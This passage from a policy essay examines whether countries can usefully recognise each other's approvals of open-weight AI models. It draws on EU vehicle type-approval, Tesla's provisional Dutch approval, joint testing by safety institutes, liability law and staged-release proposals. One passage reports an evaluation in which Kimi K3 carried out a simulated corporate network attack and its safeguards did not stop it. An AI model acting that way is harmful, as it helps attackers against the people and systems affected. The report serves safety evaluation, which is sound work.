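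The EU then restored some of the control its members had given up. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* summarises the new rules, which have applied since September 2020. Each country must test at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new ones it registers, with a minimum of five a year. Germany, which registers about 2.8 million new cars a year, has to test only about 70.

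The Commission can also test cars itself. If it hires a laboratory, it cannot choose the one that did the original approval test, which reduces the chance that the same people miss a fault twice. According to Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts*, the Commission can order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. A member state can act against a dangerous or non-compliant car on its own territory without waiting for the country that approved it.

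These powers are useful because governments can find the cars, each of which has a registration number and an owner. German authorities took some Volkswagens off the road when their owners refused the repair. The EU's power to request the recall of an AI model is much less useful once the weights are public, because nobody has a register of the copies. Testing published weights would still be worthwhile, since users could learn of the dangers and defenders could learn what to fix.

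### Tesla's provisional approval

The EU has always let member countries keep some control over imports of technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. A national authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Other countries may accept that approval or wait for the Commission, which decides for the whole EU after the member states vote.

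The Dutch authority, RDW, used this procedure on 10 April 2026 to approve a Tesla system that steers and controls the car while the driver watches the road. RDW says in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that it spent more than a year and a half testing the system and that correct use improves road safety. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, expressed alarm that a committee might soon open Europe's roads to the system based on one national approval.

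Other authorities did their own checks. Traficom (2026), the Finnish regulator, said in June that it viewed the system positively overall but wasn't ready to accept the Dutch approval. It wanted to know whether a driver with hands off the wheel could take over in time on a slippery road, and how the car would overtake on winding Finnish highways. It also noted that drivers could set the system to go up to 50 percent above the detected speed limit. Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

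Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Tesla, under pressure from France, Germany and others, tightened its monitoring of drivers and cut the maximum by which the car can exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 percent. It also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving", which critics considered misleading. Finland accepted the Dutch approval in November, and France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour.

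Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports that emails obtained by Reuters also show Tesla pushing RDW to scale back its review and objecting to a €365,000 bill. That doesn't prove the Dutch review was poor, and the Finns also saw real benefits in the system. But a company has a strong reason to pressure the regulator whose approval comes first, and it would have an even stronger one if that approval decided the matter for every country.

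The EU vote on Tesla's self-driving system is due on 15 December. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. If the Commission refuses, the Dutch approval ends six months later, along with the acceptances by nearly a dozen other countries. Tesla can also change or disable the system in cars it has already sold through a software update, which makes the system more like a hosted model than a published one.

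Sweden and France could bargain with Tesla because the Dutch approval hadn't put the system on their roads. But if a Dutch regulator let a developer publish a model's weights provisionally and only in the Netherlands, people in Stockholm could download them the same day, and the developer would have little reason to change the model before the other countries voted.

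## Which parts of mutual recognition still work for open weights?

Country B might also accept A's permission for businesses to host, buy or build on a model, in addition to A's inspections, test results and release decisions. Once a model's weights are published, accepting some of these four is still useful, but accepting others is nearly pointless.

| What B accepts or refuses | Before publication | After publication |
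|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the developer | Accepting saves B a visit. If B refuses, it must send its own inspectors, and A may not let them in | Helps B judge the developer's reports and its next model |
| Test results | Can give B a reason to ask for a delay, and time to prepare | Helps B decide what to fix and whom to warn. B can also repeat the tests on its own copy |
| Decision to release | Matters only if A has agreed to wait for B's answer | Accepting gives people in B nothing new, and refusing takes little away |
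| Permission to host, buy or build | Lets businesses plan | Largely decides whether law-abiding companies in B use the model |

### Inspecting the developer

Inspecting a developer of open weights is mostly useful before publication. A drug factory makes new batches for years and any of them can go wrong, so inspectors keep coming back. A developer makes a set of weights once, and other people then copy it. Before publication, inspectors can check whether the developer protects the weights from theft and whether it really ran its reported tests on the model it is about to release.

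The rules that inspectors would check are becoming more alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. It cites examples including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and finds that they share core priorities with rules abroad. Inspectors from California and the EU could therefore ask a developer many of the same questions, and one inspection might satisfy both. But developers write these frameworks themselves, so passing an inspection may only mean that a company followed its own lax rules.

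Once the weights are public, no one needs to steal them, so the inspectors' findings about security no longer matter for that model. Their findings about honesty still matter, because if they discover that the developer left bad results out of its safety report, B should distrust the developer's other reports too.

### Sharing test results

B can still use A's test results after publication, whether or not it agrees with A's decision. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China that countries that distrust each other don't have to take each other's word for the results, because anyone can test open weights. They suggest that the United States and China start with a technical working group on open-weight models, which might later agree on shared standards for the riskiest ones. They also warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon.

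B can check A's results most thoroughly only after A's approval has taken effect. To check them earlier, B's testers need access from the developer, and the developer's government can hinder this. The US government hindered access for Britain's institute until October, according to The Straits Times.

National institutes already test models together. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their network, which began in 2024 and has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. China, the main source of capable open-weight models, isn't a member.

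The network had run three joint exercises by July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, which measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another, which tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI names nine participants in the agent exercise, and the United States isn't among them.

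The language tests are useful to a country like Kenya, because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Swahili. They test the model as its developer made it, which helps B predict harm to ordinary users, most of whom will use that version or something close to it. But an attacker will remove the refusals first, so before relying on A's tests for misuse, B should ask whether A's testers removed them too. Even then, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because people who have the weights will keep finding ways to get more out of it.

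In July the network finished its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It gives outside evaluators advice on matters such as choosing tests and making results comparable, but it doesn't commit any institute to accept another's results. Members also still pursue national interests. CAISI announced in February that it would keep advocating for American interests in the network's discussions.

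Secrecy is a harder problem than comparability. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about each evaluation, except details that would help attackers or spoil the test for future models. This exception is sensible, but B may have to rely on a result without seeing the test questions. Britain's drug regulator wouldn't accept a foreign report on those terms. But a government might reasonably refuse to share its questions about nerve agents, so institutes would need a confidential way to show each other the sensitive parts.

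*Looking ahead* (2025), on cooperation between the EU's AI Office and the British institute, is roughly right to suggest that the two align their methods closely enough to recognise each other's measurements of risk, while tailoring the thresholds to their own needs.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will also support joint testing, because they don't want to arrange access separately for every institute or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. It also suggests that institutes could specialise, for example with one studying how models work internally and another studying biological risks. That would protect against shared mistakes better than having ten institutes run the same benchmark.

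### Accepting another country's release decision

When countries A and B agree to accept each other's drug approvals, companies in each country can sell in the other without a second application. This gives A a reason to regulate carefully, because B can suspend the agreement if A's regulator becomes careless, and A's companies would then have to apply separately to sell in B.

If A approves an open-weight model under the same treaty and the developer publishes the weights, people in B have access without B's acceptance. B's refusal may stop some businesses from using the model, but it won't stop anyone determined to. B therefore has very little to offer A in return for more careful decisions, and it faces much the same danger whether or not it signs the treaty.

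Suspending a careless partner doesn't help much either. If B learns that A has wrongly approved three dangerous models, it can stop accepting A's approvals, but the three models will stay on people's disks. The next model A approves will also reach B, just without B's formal acceptance. B might even end up worse off if A responded by no longer sharing its test results.

Country C, which never joined the treaty, gets all four models too. It had no chance to object and may never have seen the tests. It also gets the benefits without signing, so it lacks the usual reason to join a trade agreement.

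*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that national regulation might fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products and the effects of their misuse cross borders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly in China, similarly concludes that single countries struggle to constrain AI and that none can stay unaffected. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch government, the signatories accept that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

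A treaty about releases could still help B if A promised to run certain tests before approving anything, or to warn B in advance. But recognising A's decision would add nothing to that benefit, and B could have asked for the promise without offering recognition.

### Legal use and liability in the second country

A supporter of mutual recognition can reply that the law still matters when the file is freely available. A hospital in B won't use a model if its lawyers think doing so is illegal, and its insurer may insist on an approved one. If B recognises A's approval, the hospital can use the model.

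This is a good reply, but it defends B's power to permit or forbid the hospital's use of the model, which doesn't depend on whether B agrees with A's decision to release it. B might accept A's judgement for customer service and reject it for diagnosing patients. Most hospitals, cloud companies and software firms would comply. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also focuses on businesses of this kind. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the terms on hosting and branding don't apply to a company's internal use, which Moonshot would have trouble detecting anyway.

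Liability needs more care, because approvals affect lawsuits differently under different laws. In the United States, patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that went through the FDA's full approval process, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* in 2008. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court declined to give drug makers similar protection against claims that their warnings were inadequate. If B's law treated approved AI models like those devices, recognising A's approval would take away the right of victims in B to sue, which is one of the few tools B still has. B would do better to treat A's approval as evidence that a company took care, and let a court weigh it.

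The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, count software as a product. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable if the software makes the product defective. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice would therefore usually have a company to sue, but a bank attacked by someone running the weights at home probably wouldn't.

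Countries can sensibly recognise each other's approvals of commercial uses, as they have done with other software. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty countries recognise each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards, mostly at the less demanding levels of scrutiny. The EU's AI Act also allows this kind of recognition. If the EU concludes an agreement with Japan, for instance, a Japanese testing body could assess AI systems for the European market where the Act requires an outside assessment. It could approve a product built on Kimi K3, but this wouldn't affect anyone who had downloaded the model itself.

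Most calls for mutual recognition in AI are about this commercial part. In UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala urges governments to recognise each other's core safety standards, and wants certificates that meet accepted technical standards to be valid across borders. He would make market access depend on a "governance passport", an auditable record of how the developer trained, tested and monitored its model. B could demand a passport from a company that sells a hosted service there, but nobody would check for one when a student downloads the published weights.

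Governments could get the economic benefits of mutual recognition by recognising each other's tests and commercial approvals, without accepting each other's decisions to publish weights. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, cite an estimate that compatible rules could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 percent a year. They add that conflicting rules hurt small companies most, because large ones can afford lawyers to deal with them. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* likewise says standard evaluations should make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

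### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for B to pressure A even if B can't stop a particular model. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. A country would have to adopt minimum safety rules and show that it enforced them. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

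The idea comes partly from aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that oversight falls short of international standards. A government that neglects its regulator therefore puts all its airlines' access to the United States at risk. Trager and colleagues would go further and make enforcing the import ban a condition of certification. Countries are usually tempted to leave punishment to others, but under this rule a member that did so would risk losing its own certificate.

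The import ban applies to weights that anyone can download only when a company builds them into something it sells. If China were uncertified, the ban could apply to Airbnb's customer service agent, because it runs on a model that Alibaba trained. It wouldn't apply to someone running the same model at home, because that person imports no goods. It would also be hard to apply to a gearbox whose designer had used the model, since customs officers can't tell that by inspecting the gearbox. Timber certifiers deal with a similar problem by tracking wood from the forest to the shop, but nobody tracks a downloaded file that way. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and that a model is harder to contain once trained.

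Their licensing rules matter more for open weights, because they apply before publication. Their example rules would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Regulators would have to require measures against unauthorised copying and forbidden kinds of retraining. A developer can't prevent retraining after publishing its weights, so a strict regulator would have to forbid open release of any model that might be dangerous when retrained.

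The proposal would thus work mainly as a threat. A country that exports many AI products would be more cautious about allowing the release of a dangerous model if it could lose those markets. The threat is weaker against a country that exports few AI products or already has trouble buying chips. It would also be expensive to carry out against the United States or China, because so many foreign companies depend on their models. And a country can meet every certification standard and still misjudge a model, in which case the weights would spread just as they would from an uncertified country.

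In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and use trade to bring in the others. The United States and China are the two most important players for open weights. According to Stanciuc, neither signed the September call for mandatory testing, which also raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

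### One model under three arrangements

Suppose a developer in A has finished an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, and A's regulator is ready to approve it on 1 March. B's hospitals run old software, and officials in B think they need months to prepare.

If approval by one country is enough, the weights go online on 1 March. B can download them, run its own tests, warn its hospitals and forbid companies to use the model, but it has almost no leverage over the developer, which has already released the weights. Nobody has to wait for the benefits. From the first day, B's hospitals can use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and attackers can use it to look for the same flaws.

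A country can still approve a release after notice and a waiting period. For example, country A notifies other countries on 1 March, lets their institutes test the model, and holds back the weights for 90 days, until 30 May. During that time, country B can find out what a retrained version can do, send A its objections and start repairing hospital software. A must answer the objections but can still publish. The Cartagena Protocol similarly requires notice before a first shipment of modified organisms, but it lets the importing country refuse.

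EU members already do something like this with each other's laws. A government that drafts a new technical rule for products must normally notify the others and wait three months, or longer if one of them objects in detail. The EU's top court held in 1996 that a government can't enforce such a rule against people if it failed to notify the others. That penalty works because a court can disregard a rule at any time, but no court could undo the publication of weights. A release agreement would therefore need another penalty, such as a large fine for the developer.

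During the three-month delay, people can keep using the previous open model, so they lose only the new model's improvements over it. Defenders could benefit considerably. If every developer waited another three months, the gap in hacking ability that AISI measured in July would widen to seven to ten months, roughly what it was through most of 2025.

If only some developers wait, the gain can be much smaller. If Moonshot had waited 90 days from 27 July, Kimi K3's weights would have come out on 25 October. But Zhipu published the stronger GLM-5.3 around the end of August, so Moonshot's wait would have given defenders only about a month. Both companies are Chinese, so China's government could have made both wait, but it couldn't have bound a developer in another country.

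Early access has its own risks. Meta's LLaMA leaked after the company shared it with approved researchers, and every foreign institute with a copy is another place the weights could be stolen from. An intelligence service might also want to use a model that can hack before other countries have fixed their systems. A would be wise to let foreign testers use the model on computers it controls instead of sending them the weights.

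The developer opens the model as a hosted service on 1 March and publishes the weights on 30 May, unless A's regulator finds a reason to stop publication. Most customers get the model immediately. Until the weights are published, B can block the service or ask the provider to close an attacker's account. B also has some leverage because the developer wants customers there, much as Tesla wanted drivers in Sweden.

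Organizations and people who need their own copy of the model lose out, such as a hospital that can't send patient records abroad. AISI also mentions safety researchers who study the weights directly, and users who want a model that the provider can't change or withdraw. A small developer might not have enough chips to serve the model to the public for three months.

Kimi K3 went through a very short version of this, with its weights published 11 days after the hosted release. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment on the seventh day. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

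So outside testers can learn something useful within a week. But Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, and AISI planned to test it more fully only after the weights came out. The testers also could not delay publication, whatever they found. A staged release protects B only if someone has to decide between stages whether to proceed.

Three months of hosting without incident shouldn't reassure B very much either, because attackers who expect the provider to close their accounts may wait for the weights. The hosted period is better at revealing harm to users, such as bad medical advice, because ordinary people use the model and complain. Testers still need to retrain a copy to learn about misuse.

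Özcan and colleagues would make the second stage depend on evidence instead of a date. They want developers to open their models only in proportion to demonstrated safety, and they recommend safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets a defined standard. The weights would then stay private on 30 May unless the developer had made such a case. This stricter rule would probably keep some harmless models closed because their developers couldn't afford the paperwork.

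A joint veto would give B real power, since A couldn't publish until every member agreed. But it would also block most safe models if members were even moderately cautious. A government could also hold up a foreign rival's release for commercial reasons, as President Trump threatened to do with Canadian aircraft. Countries that publish many models would probably not join.

B's best realistic option is probably to combine notice with hosted access, so that foreign institutes test the weights while the public uses the hosted version. The two periods overlap, so combining them adds no further delay. A still makes the decision, and B has to hope that A takes its objections seriously.

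B also needs someone who can do the testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements in several relevant areas, including one that covers the governance of open-source AI. A country without a capable institute is in roughly the same position as the Gambia, which had the right to refuse a cough syrup but no laboratory to test it. Such a country would gain little from 90 days' notice unless A sent its test results too.
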